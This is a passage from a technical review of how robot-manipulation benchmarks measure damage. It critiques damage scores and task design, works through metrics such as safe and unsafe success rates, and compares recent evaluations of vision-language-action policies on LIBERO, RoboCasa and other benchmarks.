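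Huang and colleagues compared some of their simulations with real objects. They squeezed blocks of tofu in three grips, with forces of 1 and 2 newtons. At 2 newtons, the tofu broke in two of the grips, along lines where the simulated stress exceeded 3 kilopascals, roughly the published breaking stress of tofu. The test is useful because it checks where the tofu breaks as well as whether it breaks.

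Their bleach bottle shows how errors in an object's modelled shape can make even a detailed simulation inaccurate. The simulation ranked two of five grips in the wrong order and overestimated how much two others would compress the bottle. When the team cut the bottle open, they found that the plastic was 1 millimetre thick at the neck and 0.85 at the bottom, but they had modelled it with uniform thickness.

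Neither the tofu nor the bottle could break in these simulations, because standard finite-element models do not include fracture. *SceneAgent* (2026), a system that turns 3D scans into simulated scenes, does simulate fracture in a few demonstrations. In one, two robot hands tear a sheet of parchment off a roll, and the tear spreads as 49 connections between elements break. In others, ceramic jars shatter after a fall. The strengths of the parchment and the ceramic are engineering estimates that nobody has yet checked against measured breaking forces.

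### A damage score that flagged every grip

A simulator that models deformation still needs a rule for deciding when deformation is damage. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *RFW-S* how such a rule can go wrong. They built a library of 83,365 soft objects in 485 everyday categories, including fruit, clothes and bags, for a simulator that lets them bend and compress.

A language model estimated each object's material values from pictures, and a simulated drop tested whether the object behaved plausibly. The settings were then frozen and the object was tested in a different way, usually by squeezing it between two plates. In an experiment with 300 bags, 325 of 8,400 runs passed the first test but failed the second, so the second test caught errors that the first had missed. Both tests were simulated, so they cannot show that a real bag would behave the same way.

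The damage score had no comparable check. Guo and colleagues used it in an experiment where a gripper had to grasp an object, lift it 3 centimetres and hold it. They tested four ways of controlling the gripper on 1,000 objects, all variants of seven basic shapes. The gripper completed the task in 3,079 of the 4,000 attempts, but the object counted as damaged in every attempt.

The score starts from the deformation gradient *F*, a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the material around a point has stretched, sheared and turned. For undisturbed material, *F* equals the identity matrix *I*. The program calculates the size of the difference, ‖*F − I*‖, by squaring the nine entries of *F − I*, adding them up and taking the square root. At each sampled moment of contact, it finds the value that 95 per cent of the particles in the object do not exceed. The largest of these values over time is *q*, and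 the damage score is

*D = (q − a) / (b − a)*, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The values *a* and *b* mark where damage starts and where it is complete. They are 0.35 and 0.75 for the least fragile objects, 0.25 and 0.60 for the middle group, and 0.15 and 0.45 for the most fragile. An object counts as damaged if *D* is at least 0.25.

The lowest score in the experiment was 0.2653, just above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.27, at least one outcome would have counted as undamaged, and with a cut-off of 0.5, so would at least half the outcomes for two of the four control methods. The finding that no object stayed intact therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, which Guo and colleagues did not calibrate against real damage.

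Rotation is a more basic problem. Suppose the gripper turns an object by 30 degrees about a vertical axis without deforming it at all. The deformation gradient is then the rotation matrix *R*, and

*F − I = R − I =*

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −0.134 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.134 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the squares is 2 × 0.134² + 2 × 0.5², or about 0.536, so ‖*F − I*‖ is about 0.73. That gives a damage score of 0.96 for the least fragile objects and 1 for the others, although the material is undamaged. A turn of about 18 degrees is enough to flag the least fragile objects, and about 9 degrees the most fragile.

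A strain measure that ignores rotation avoids this error. One standard choice is the Green strain:

*E = ½(FᵀF − I)*

For a pure rotation, *RᵀR* equals *I*, so *E* is 0. If the gripper squashes the object by 10 per cent in one direction and leaves the others unchanged, *E* has one non-zero entry, −0.095. Guo and colleagues' score ranks these two cases in the wrong order. The squashed object has a ‖*F − I*‖ of 0.1 and a damage score of 0, while the rotated object scores almost 1.

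Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the score reacts to rotation and that they would have to recompute the results to use a different measure. They do not report how far the objects turned, so readers cannot tell how much of the damage was real. Some of it may have been, since the gripper squeezed soft objects by a noticeable fraction of their width. But one of the four methods tried five degrees of closure, from 10 to 60 per cent, and kept the outcome with the lowest damage score unless another had completed the task intact. Even then, every result was above the cut-off, so the score cannot separate the gentlest of these grips from the tightest and gives a robot little reason to grip gently.

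Two easy tests would have exposed the problem before the experiment. One is to turn an object without squeezing it and check that the score stays at zero. The other is to score grips known to be harmless and check that they pass.

### The tofu replay

Guo and colleagues also simulated two grips on a block of tofu, one that crushed it and one that carried it to another plate intact. They then sent the same gripper closure commands to a real Piper robot arm. The real tofu broke under the first set of commands and survived the second.

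The paper concludes from this that the simulated material is physically accurate and reproduces the boundary between damaging and harmless closure. But two grips on one kind of object show only that the boundary lies somewhere between the two closures, not that the simulation puts it in the right place. Simulated tofu that was much too strong or too weak could have given the same two results, and so could a simple rule that tighter grips break tofu.

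The replay also does not test the damage score in the grasping experiment. For the tofu, the simulator used a separate model in which the material weakens as permanent deformation builds up, so the score based on *F − I* did not affect the result.

A stronger test would use many blocks and a series of closures between the two extremes. Researchers could then find the closure at which half of the real blocks break and compare it with the simulated value. Repeating this with eggs, fruit and cups would show whether a method works beyond tofu. The result would have to be a range of forces rather than a single threshold, because individual eggs vary in strength.

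### Choosing between the methods

None of the methods has passed such a test, so the choice depends mainly on what kind of damage matters and how much computing time is available. Health scores are fast enough to use in training, while a solver provides a better-founded basis for judging whether a grip causes damage. A benchmark could use health scores throughout and run the solver only on grips whose force is close to the threshold.

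| Method | Inputs | Coverage | Cost | Validation against real damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health scores (Balaji and colleagues) | Hand-set limits for each object; simulated forces, temperatures and liquids | Blows, squeezes, heat and liquid, including damage to the robot | Simple arithmetic at every physics step | Less visible damage on a real arm after training; no breaking tests for the thresholds |
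| Fixed limits (Fan and colleagues) | Limits from standards and hardware ratings; recorded forces, positions, angles and torques | Rough handling of any object, without regard to its strength | Seconds for hundreds of stored episodes | No breaking tests; results rescored with other limits |
| Solver after the episode (Park and colleagues) | 3D shape, wall thickness and sourced material properties; recorded grips | Two-sided grips only | About 5 to 50 minutes per grip | Eggshell breaking loads within 8 to 21%; no robot tests |
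| Soft-body simulation (Huang and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | Deformable 3D model, material values and a rule for what counts as damage | Deformation during the grip; fracture only with an additional model | 2 to 7 minutes per grip for Huang and colleagues | Tofu and a few other objects; none for the score based on *F − I* |

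## Benchmark tasks and measures that separate completion from damage

A damage estimate can distinguish careful policies from careless ones only on tasks where the two behave differently. All successful runs get the same damage label if nothing within reach can break, or if the robot cannot finish without crushing something. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose suitable tasks as well as a score, and either choice can change which policy ranks highest.

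### A tempting shortcut and a careful solution

A useful benchmark task has a quick solution that causes damage and a slower one that does not. If causing damage does not save time, a low damage rate is weak evidence that the robot is careful. A high damage rate may be due to the task itself if the robot has no way to complete it without damage.

Balaji and colleagues designed OopsieBench, the set of tasks in *OOPSIEVERSE*, with this choice in mind. It has 21 task designs, many of which exist in both of their simulators, for a total of 32 task instances: 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa. Most of them offer an easy strategy that risks damage and a safer one that needs gentler contact, another direction of approach or a detour around a hazard. Three examples show the range:

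- In the plate task, the robot starts with a plate in its gripper and has to put it down on a target. The shortcut is to let go. A policy trained only to reach the target learned to do exactly that, because dropping the plate reduces the distance fastest.
- In the pouring task, the robot fills a cup near a laptop. Careless pouring can still fill the cup, but some of the water may land on the laptop.
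- In the breakfast task, the robot puts a mug and an egg on a tray and carries the tray to the dining table. Hurrying saves time but may send both to the floor.

The plate task has the best evidence that its shortcut is tempting, since a learning algorithm found it without help.

A benchmark designer also has to show that a task can be completed without damage. The online task list for RobIn Lab's *OopsieBench* shows a safe and an unsafe execution for 26 of its 29 entries and marks the other three as still to come. One safe execution is enough to show that a task can be done safely, but not that a policy could easily learn to do it that way.

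Park and colleagues included a task in ManiPhysicsBench only if a scripted program could complete it and pass the damage assessment with at least one gripping force. The program moves the arm along a fixed path, using the object's exact position from the simulator, and tries different forces within the robot's range. They ran this check separately for each robot, because an object that fits one gripper may not fit another.

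The script has an advantage over the policies, which have to locate the object from camera images. To give the policies a fair chance, Park and colleagues chose objects that look fragile, such as an egg or a thin-walled cup. They also changed the software that runs the policies, because its default settings round every gripper command to fully open or fully closed. That rounding would have prevented a policy from closing the gripper halfway, even if it had learned to.

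Designers who reuse existing tasks cannot rely on such a check, but they can look afterwards for tasks that may have no safe solution. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the policy with the lowest share of successes that broke a limit. That share was at least 20 per cent on 15 tasks, including four where it was above 50 per cent. A high minimum means that no tested policy found a reliably safe solution, although one may exist. On one of the four tasks, pressing the start button of a microwave, the policy with the lowest share still broke a limit in 57 per cent of its successes. A person can press that button gently, so the policies are probably at fault. The cause is less clear for the task of taking an object out of a drawer, which no policy completed within the limits.

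### Sturdy objects as controls

A policy may fail more often with an egg than with a box because the egg is harder to pick up, rather than because it is fragile. A benchmark therefore needs to vary fragility separately from how hard an object is to handle. The cleanest comparison would use two objects of the same shape, weight and friction, only one of which breaks easily.

Park and colleagues approximate this with groups of three objects. One group contains an egg, a cherry tomato and a walnut, and another contains a boiled potato, a strawberry and a plum. Within each group, they kept the size, grip, goal and required motion as similar as they could. They define difficulty only by how narrow the range is between the force needed to lift the object and the force that damages it.

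The walnut is an imperfect match for the egg. The egg is 45 millimetres wide and 56 long, while the walnut measures 33 millimetres at most. Averaged over the public policies, the success rate on SimplerEnv was 45 per cent for the egg and 57 per cent for the walnut, but on LIBERO it was 23 per cent for the egg and 5 per cent for the walnut. The walnut can therefore be harder to handle, even though it is much harder to break. A comparison between the two should include the share of successes that left the object intact as well as the safe success rate.

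Sturdy objects also test whether the damage measure flags harmless grips as damaging. The largest force per jaw on the walnut in any successful episode was 16 newtons, while published tests found that walnut shells begin to break at 40 newtons or more.

A policy could do well on a benchmark of only fragile objects by gripping everything weakly. Park and colleagues added a separate task with a slippery ice cube, which falls out of a loose grip. A policy that handles both the egg and the ice cube has to adjust its grip to the object.

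### Existing tasks or new hazards

Researchers can score damage in existing tasks or build new scenes around hazards. Fan and colleagues used existing tasks, which keeps success rates comparable with published ones and lets released policies run without further training. Many of these policies were trained for the same benchmarks, so unfamiliar scenes are unlikely to explain any rough handling.

Nobody designed these scenes to test how carefully a robot acts, so a policy may have a clean record because there was nothing to knock over. Old scenes can also contain faults that matter only once someone measures force. Fan and colleagues found that 17 of 22,500 episodes broke a limit before the robot had moved, and 12 of those 17 started from the same state.

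Lyu and colleagues argue for the second route. In their view, risk depends largely on the scene, including where the hazards are, how much room the robot has and which steps must come first, so safety should be part of the task from the start. They composed their 66 scenarios by hand from the objects and tasks of RoboTwin, a simulation benchmark for two-armed robots, using three operations:

1. Hazard injection adds something dangerous or fragile but keeps the original goal. A designer might put a hot pan beside the object that the robot has to fetch.
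2. Constraint tightening narrows what the robot may do, for example with a lower force limit, a wider clearance around a glass or a forbidden strip along the table edge.
3. Ordering conditions require one step before another. The robot must open a container before inserting something, or line up both arms before passing an object between them.

These operations make dangerous situations common enough to study, and designers can vary them one at a time. Lyu and colleagues also vary the layout, the instruction and the camera image separately. Darkening the image, for example, leaves the physical scene unchanged, so any extra damage comes from the change in what the policy sees.

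A new scene may be unfamiliar as well as hazardous. If a policy hits a hot pan, it may be poor at avoiding hazards, or it may have failed because the pan was unfamiliar. Tightening a constraint can turn the same motion from safe to unsafe without changing anything physical. The rate of unsafe episodes in composed scenes therefore depends on the designer's choices and is not an estimate of how often the robot would do damage in an ordinary kitchen.

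Existing tasks are better for comparing released policies, while composed scenes are better for finding out what makes a policy fail. A designer could combine the two by running each policy from the same starting state with a wine glass beside the target, with a steel cup of the same shape in its place, and with neither. Comparing the glass and cup versions would show whether the policy treats fragile things differently, and comparing both with the version without an obstacle would show how much any obstacle disrupts it.

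Scenes and measures can be chosen separately. DamageSim, for instance, can also run on existing BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa tasks if someone supplies settings for the objects.

### Four outcomes and three policies

Lyu and colleagues classify each episode by whether the robot completed the task and whether it did damage, and report all four combinations: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Separating safe from unsafe failures matters because a robot that stops short of the shelf has done less harm than one that knocks everything off the shelf and then drops the box.

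Some papers report only the success rate *S*, the share *D* of all episodes without damage, and the unsafe success rate *U*. Readers can recover the four outcomes from these:

- safe success = *S − U*
- unsafe success = *U*
- safe failure = *D − (S − U)*
- unsafe failure = *1 − D − U*

Suppose two policies each attempt the cereal-box task 100 times. Policy A succeeds 90 times, with damage in 40 of those episodes, and fails 10 times, with damage in 8. Policy B succeeds 70 times, with damage in 7, and fails 30 times, with damage in 3. A third policy, Idle, never moves.

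| Outcome | A | B | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 50 | 63 | 0 |
| Unsafe success | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 2 | 27 | 100 |
| Unsafe failure | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Each of the three policies comes first on at least one common measure.

| Measure | A | B | Idle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 70% | 0% | A |
| Safe success rate | 50% | 63% | 0% | B |
| Episodes without damage | 52% | 90% | 100% | Idle |
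| Unsafe success rate | 40% | 7% | 0% | Idle |
| Damage among successes | 44% | 10% | undefined | B |
| Damage among failures | 80% | 10% | 0% | Idle |

Damage should be reported together with success because Idle has a perfect damage record without doing anything. To check whether inactivity had inflated their own results, Fan and colleagues counted the episodes in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task group, and at most 7.2 per cent in the others. Robots that never make contact therefore had little effect on the results, but the count does not include robots that touch the table and then give up.

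The unsafe success rate divides policy A's 40 unsafe successes by all 100 episodes, while the share of damage among successes divides them by the 90 successes. If A succeeded half as often but was no more careful, with 25 safe and 20 unsafe successes, its unsafe success rate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, but the share among successes would remain 44 per cent. That share is therefore better for judging how carefully a policy works when it succeeds, while rates over all episodes are better for predicting what will happen when someone runs the robot.

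Comparing policies by their damage rate among successful episodes is also biased, because the policies succeed in different episodes. A weak policy may succeed only when the shelf is nearly empty and there is little to break.

The safe success rate is the best single summary of the six, but it is not enough on its own because it omits how many of the other episodes caused damage. A policy with 63 safe successes and 37 unsafe failures would match B's 63 per cent, although B does damage in only 10 episodes.

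A single score would need a fixed penalty for damage. Suppose each success earns 1 point and each episode with damage loses *c* points. Over 100 episodes, A then scores 90 − 48*c*, B scores 70 − 10*c* and Idle scores 0. A is best if *c* is below about 0.53, B is best between 0.53 and 7, and Idle is best above 7. If researchers publish all four outcomes, readers can apply their own penalty, and someone stacking dented cereal boxes could reasonably choose a different policy from someone shelving wine glasses.

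### How bad, how much and how long

The four outcomes don't distinguish a scratch from a shattered laptop. Suppose A does 5 health points of damage in each of its 48 damaging episodes, and B does 60 in each of its 10. Averaged over all 100 episodes, A does 2.4 points of damage per episode and B does 6, so B does more damage overall, though less often.

Even within one episode, severity can mean the worst-case depth of a violation, its accumulated excess, or the time spent over the limit. Suppose the force limit is 200 newtons, and a robot strikes a shelf at 400 newtons for one time step in one episode and leans on it at 240 newtons for 20 steps in another. The strike has the greater worst-case depth, at 200 newtons over the limit compared with 40. But the lean has four times the accumulated excess, at 800 newton-steps compared with 200, and spends 20 times as long over the limit.

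The measure should depend on the kind of damage. An eggshell cracks at the peak load, so the peak matters most. Heat can build up in a plastic toy, so a measure summed over time is more suitable. If a robot keeps passing close to a hot pan but has not yet caused damage, the time it spends near the pan is the best indication of risk.

Lyu and colleagues measure that time as risk exposure time, the number of steps on which at least one safety margin is below its warning buffer. In their pot-lifting episode, the robot spent 40 per cent of the time too close to heat, about 60 per cent too close to a spatial boundary and 5 per cent near the force limit. Because these periods overlap, the combined figure is 62 per cent. Only the spatial margin fell below zero, and only briefly.

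Exposure time can mislead in two ways. A slow robot spends more steps near the pan than a fast one on the same path, so a benchmark should report seconds as well as the share of the episode. Exposure time also measures lasting changes poorly. In the LIBERO recordings of Fan and colleagues, an object the robot had pushed too far typically stayed out of place for 31 per cent of the episode. A salt shaker displaced at the start would therefore have a much longer exposure than one displaced the same distance just before the end.

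Balaji and colleagues report health averaged over the episode, which has a similar flaw. If the only tracked object is a wine glass, the average is about 50 when the robot destroys it halfway through the episode and about 90 when the robot destroys it in the last tenth. Health at the end would be 0 in both cases and is the better measure of the loss.

Lyu and colleagues also combine success and risk in a safety-adjusted success rate:

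*SASR(λ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 if episode i is a safe success, otherwise 0] · exp(−λ · CCᵢ / Tᵢ)*

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *CCᵢ* is the cumulative safety cost of episode *i*, *Tᵢ* is its length in steps, and *λ* sets how heavily risk counts. With *λ* at 0, the formula gives the plain safe success rate. Lyu and colleagues set *λ* to 1. If all of A's safe successes had a cost of 0.1 per step and all of B's had 0.5, A would score 50 × 0.905, or about 45 per cent, and B 63 × 0.607, or about 38 per cent. A would then overtake B because its safe successes stayed further from danger, even though 48 of its other 50 episodes involved damage. Any episode that is not a safe success scores zero, whether the robot broke a glass or ran out of time. Lyu and colleagues sensibly use the formula only as a secondary summary.

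### What a report has to include

Readers need the thresholds behind every damage rate, the gripper controller settings and the exact task version. The *OOPSIEVERSE* paper reports 17 tasks in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, while RobIn Lab lists 13 and 16. Some tasks share a name but differ between simulators. In the RoboCasa version of the shelving task, for example, the robot puts the cereal box on a table mat.

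Confidence intervals matter because many results rest on few episodes. Fan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is reliable even for proportions near 0 and 100 per cent. For averages such as severity, they use a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded episodes 10,000 times to measure how much the average varies. In the worked example, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the safe success rate is 40 to 60 per cent for A and 53 to 72 per cent for B. An approximate interval for the difference runs from −1 to 27 points, so 100 episodes each are not quite enough to show that B is better. With the same rates over 200 episodes each, the interval would run from 3 to 23 points.

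Observing no damage in a small sample does not rule out a substantial damage rate. After 30 episodes without damage, the number that Balaji and colleagues run per task, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the damage rate is 11 per cent. After 12 such episodes, the number that Park and colleagues run per policy and object, it is 24 per cent. Rates calculated only over successes are based on even fewer episodes. One policy's 100 per cent preservation rate for the cherry tomato on SimplerEnv comes from only three successes.

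A benchmark should also report what the robot damaged. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 and OpenVLA-7B kept within the limits in similar shares of episodes, 75.5 and 78 per cent. But Fan and colleagues' breakdown shows that π0.5 mostly pushed neighbouring objects, while OpenVLA-7B's arm touched itself in 12.5 per cent of episodes. The first problem requires more care around clutter, and the second requires better control of the arm. For many OopsieBench tasks, such as turning on a stove, the expected damage is to the knob or the robot, and a single safe completion rate does not show which was damaged.

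The report should also list the tracked objects, because a designer could make a policy look safer by tracking fewer of them. OopsieBench tracks six objects in the shelving task but only the robot in the counter-wiping task. If each tracked object had an independent 5 per cent chance of damage per episode, 5 per cent of episodes would be unsafe with one tracked object and 26 per cent with six.

Finally, "safe" should have one definition throughout. Balaji and colleagues count a completed task as safe in their imitation-learning experiments if the health of every object stays above 95. In their test of VLA models, a safe completion allows no damage events at all. An episode that leaves a plate at 97 is therefore safe in the first experiment but not in the second. They had to judge safety differently on the real robot, where no health score exists, so they looked for visible breakage, spills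 and unsafe contact. But the two simulated experiments could have used the same rule. As published, their safe completion rates are not directly comparable. Publishing each object's lowest health in every episode would let readers apply either definition to both.

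## How often current policies succeed while doing damage

In four recent evaluations, robot policies often damaged something or broke a safety limit while successfully completing a task. The share of successes affected ranged from an eighth to more than four fifths, depending on the policy, the tasks and what the evaluators counted as unsafe.

### Ordinary tabletop and kitchen tasks

In the largest of the four evaluations, Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies over 22,500 episodes, using the released versions without further training. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO, with 200 episodes per policy in each of its four suites, and nine on 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with 50 episodes per policy on each task. Three policies were tested on both.

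On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes. Those 15 still broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. The table shows the averages over all 18 policies for each suite.

| LIBERO suite | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (groceries into a basket) | 96.7% | 90.9% | 5.9% |
| Spatial (a bowl onto a plate) | 96.4% | 84.0% | 12.4% |
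| Goal (drawers, knobs, a wine rack) | 94.7% | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 83.9% | 58.1% | 25.8% |

The first three suites have almost the same success rate, but a success in Goal is more than twice as likely to be unsafe as one in Spatial. In the unsafe Spatial successes, the robot had usually pushed a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, which may do no harm. In Goal, the most common violation for 17 of the 18 policies was a contact force above 200 newtons, which is more likely to break something.

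In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successes broke a limit.

| Policy | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 20.1% | 12.3% | 38% |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 22.6% | 19.8% | 47% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% | 46% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 56% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 24.6% | 46% |
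| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 41% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 33.7% | 30.4% | 47% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 37.2% | 31.1% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 37.7% | 46% |

Excessive force was again the most frequent problem. The robot also tipped the object it was carrying by more than 15 degrees in 47 per cent of the episodes where the tilt limit applied.

Most of these violations were moderate. On average, 25.1 per cent of kitchen episodes were unsafe successes, but only 4.5 per cent were successes in which a violation reached its threshold for severe, such as a force of 400 newtons, or the arm touched itself. On LIBERO, the figures were 17.9 and 7.1 per cent.

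### Doors, buttons and eggs

Balaji and colleagues tested Nvidia's GR00T on eight household tasks, again without training it for them. They counted a success as safe only if no tracked object lost any health.

| Task | Simulator | Success rate | Safe success rate | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | OmniGibson | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Ignite wood | OmniGibson | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
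| Pick up a scrubber | OmniGibson | 28% | 8% | 85.0 |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | OmniGibson | 8% | 4% | 71.3 |
| Open a single door | RoboCasa | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Turn on a microwave | RoboCasa | 92% | 12% | 41.5 |
| Turn on a stove | RoboCasa | 88% | 8% | 21.9 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | RoboCasa | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

The four RoboCasa tasks average 73 per cent success and 18 per cent safe success. The OmniGibson tasks average 47 and 4 per cent.

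Two details in the published results need correcting. The paper gives 30 episodes per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes. It also prints the stove's average health as 0.2192, while the other values are on a 100-point scale. An undamaged episode scores 100, and 8 per cent of the stove episodes ended without damage, so the average must be at least 8. The printed value is therefore probably a fraction of 1, and it appears above as 21.9.

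The gap between success and safe success for the microwave door is far too large to be due to chance, even with 25 episodes. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals are 75 to 98 per cent for success and 1 to 20 per cent for safe success.

Two teams tested whether robots do damage when they press a microwave button. DamageSim recorded damage in 87 per cent of GR00T's successes, and even the most careful policy that Fan and colleagues tested exceeded a fixed limit in more than half of its successes. The percentages are not comparable because the teams used different policies and damage measures, but both found that robots press the button too hard.

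Park and colleagues studied how robots grip objects such as eggs, strawberries and paper cups. Released VLA models succeeded in 48.3 per cent of episodes on SimplerEnv, but succeeded safely in only 13.5 per cent. On LIBERO, they succeeded in 12.3 per cent of episodes and succeeded safely in 1.9 per cent. These averages imply that about 72 per cent of successes on SimplerEnv and 85 per cent on LIBERO involved a grip strong enough to damage the object.

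To find out why, they examined the commands the policies sent to the gripper. Most commands were close to fully open or fully closed, and the pattern was much the same for every object. A policy that adapted its grip would have sent different commands for an egg and a walnut. The pattern matches the open-or-closed labels in the usual training data.

With the simulated gripper's settings, commanding it to close fully on the egg produces about 22 newtons per jaw, far above the roughly 5 newtons that start to crack the shell. A target opening of 40 millimetres would hold the egg safely with 2.5 newtons, but the policies rarely send such intermediate commands.

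### Damage in failed episodes

Lyu and colleagues reported all four outcomes for four policies in their hazard scenarios, with 50 episodes for each combination of policy, task and setting. One policy, OpenVLA-oft, is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Two others, RDT and DP, generate actions by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. The fourth, ACT, is a behavioural cloning policy.

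| Outcome | OpenVLA-oft | RDT | DP | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 42% | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Unsafe success | 6% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Safe failure | 37% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Unsafe failure | 15% | 26% | 32% | 37% |
| Unsafe share of successes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| Unsafe share of failures | 28.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |

All four policies had more unsafe failures than unsafe successes. ACT crossed a hard safety limit in nearly half of its episodes, and three quarters of those episodes also failed.

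The policies did worst in episodes with hot or energised zones. OpenVLA-oft achieved a safe success in 35 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of episodes where the hazard was doing steps in the wrong order. For ACT, the figures were 12 and 27 per cent. Lyu and colleagues suggest that avoiding a hot surface requires more precise spatial reasoning than following steps in order.

In the larger evaluation, which covered 18,000 episodes, Fan and colleagues also found violations more often in failures (58 per cent) than in successes (22 per cent). This does not prove that failing causes damage, because a difficult task can lead to both, and a collision can itself make the robot fail.

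GR00T succeeded in 20 per cent of its attempts to move an object into the microwave, and each success was free of damage, with a health of 100. Average health over all episodes was 29.3, so the failed episodes must have averaged only about 12. This would seem to be GR00T's safest task if damage were measured only in successful episodes.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The table shows how much the share of unsafe successes varies between evaluations.

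| Evaluation | What makes an episode unsafe | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | Any broken limit, from 5 mm of movement to 200 N of force | 20% |
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365 | Any broken limit | 46% |
| Balaji and colleagues, eight tasks | Any loss of health | 82% |
| Park and colleagues, SimplerEnv | A grip above the object's damage threshold | 72% |
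| Park and colleagues, LIBERO | A grip above the object's damage threshold | 85% |
| Lyu and colleagues, RoboTwin | Any breach of a hard limit on force, heat, distance or order | 12.5 to 37.5% |

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning, because a grip that cracks an egg can stay within the fixed limits, while a harmless nudge to a salt shaker can exceed them. This is partly why LIBERO appears in the table with both 20 and 85 per cent.

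The evaluations also use different tasks. Park and colleagues chose fragile objects, while the ordinary LIBERO tasks involve many sturdy ones. OpenVLA-oft succeeds in 97.8 per cent of ordinary LIBERO episodes but only 48 per cent of the hazard scenarios. Policies can therefore be meaningfully compared only within the same evaluation.

### Does skill bring safety?

Lyu and colleagues found that policies that succeeded more often had a smaller share of unsafe runs among both their successes and their failures. They lean towards the view that damage comes only from clumsiness, so better policies would do less of it even if nobody measured or penalised it. They conclude that safety is part of competence in perception and control, and that researchers should not rely only on filters added afterwards.

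The pattern is consistent and rules out the worry that weak policies look safe because they do little. But it rests on four policies that differ in design as well as skill, and the best succeeds in fewer than half of its episodes. The results therefore support the claim that a poor policy can become safer by becoming more competent, but they cannot show whether damage disappears once a policy succeeds almost every time.

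On LIBERO, near-perfect success came with very different amounts of unsafe behaviour, even for the same policy. The policy MolmoAct2 completed all 200 episodes in the Spatial suite but broke a limit in 21 of them. In the same suite, π0.5 had a success rate of 99 per cent and an unsafe success rate of 23.5 per cent. In the Object suite, π0.5 never failed, and its unsafe success rate was only 2 per cent.

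Newer versions of a policy can also succeed more often without being much safer. On LIBERO, OpenVLA had a success rate of 69.4 per cent, and its fine-tuned successor reached 97.8 per cent. The safety rate, the share of all episodes without a violation, rose only from 77.4 to 80.1 per cent. From π0 to π0.5, the success rate on LIBERO rose by almost three percentage points, while the safety rate barely changed. In the kitchens, however, the success rate rose by ten points and the safety rate by seven. GR00T-N1.7 did worse than GR00T-N1.6 on both measures on LIBERO.

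Fan and colleagues also compared how policies ranked on success rate and safety rate. Within the same task group, Kendall's tau between the two rates was 0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one in roughly two thirds of cases. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five groups. Tau was higher, at 0.53, across 76 combinations of policy and task group, but 78 per cent of the pairs used to calculate it compare results from different task groups, and hard tasks lower both rates.

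Five RoboCasa policies that started from the same states had success rates from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, but between 45.5 and 47.5 per cent of each policy's successes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the most successful policy, had almost twice as many safe successes as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, the least successful, and almost twice as many unsafe ones. Counting failures as well, about 50 of every 100 Xiaomi-Robotics-1 episodes were unsafe, compared with about 48 for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

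The stronger policies may be somewhat more careful than the constant share suggests, since they also complete harder tasks. A fairer test would compare two policies only on starting states from which both succeed. But the user still has to deal with the damage, whether it comes from carelessness or from attempting harder tasks.

The two evaluations are compatible if damage has more than one cause. A policy that aims badly will hit a hot pan, and better aim reduces both collisions and failures. But if the training data label every grip as "closed", a policy can imitate them perfectly and still crack the egg. Better imitation would help the robot reach the egg but not hold it more gently. Training that rewards only success doesn't teach gentleness either. The two LIBERO policies trained with reinforcement learning each had an unsafe success rate of 20 per cent, slightly above the average of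 18.8 per cent for the 13 other policies with more than 90 per cent success. Two policies are too few to show that reinforcement learning raises this rate, but their results give no sign that it lowers the rate by default.

### How much the results could change

Like the safety rate, the unsafe share of successes depends heavily on the force limit. Tightening the limit from 500 to 100 newtons raises the share from 10.5 to 37.2 per cent on LIBERO and from 25.5 to 71.1 per cent on RoboCasa-365. When Fan and colleagues relaxed the limits on force, movement, tilt and torque together, only 2.4 per cent of LIBERO successes were still unsafe, compared with 19 per cent on RoboCasa. The evidence of unsafe successes is therefore more robust for RoboCasa's kitchens than for LIBERO's tabletops.

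Some episodes also count as unsafe only because of force spikes that last a single step. Excluding these spikes, the 15 most successful LIBERO policies are unsafe in 10 to 22 per cent of episodes, down from 18 to 28 per cent. In the kitchens, 26 to 46 per cent of successful episodes are still unsafe.

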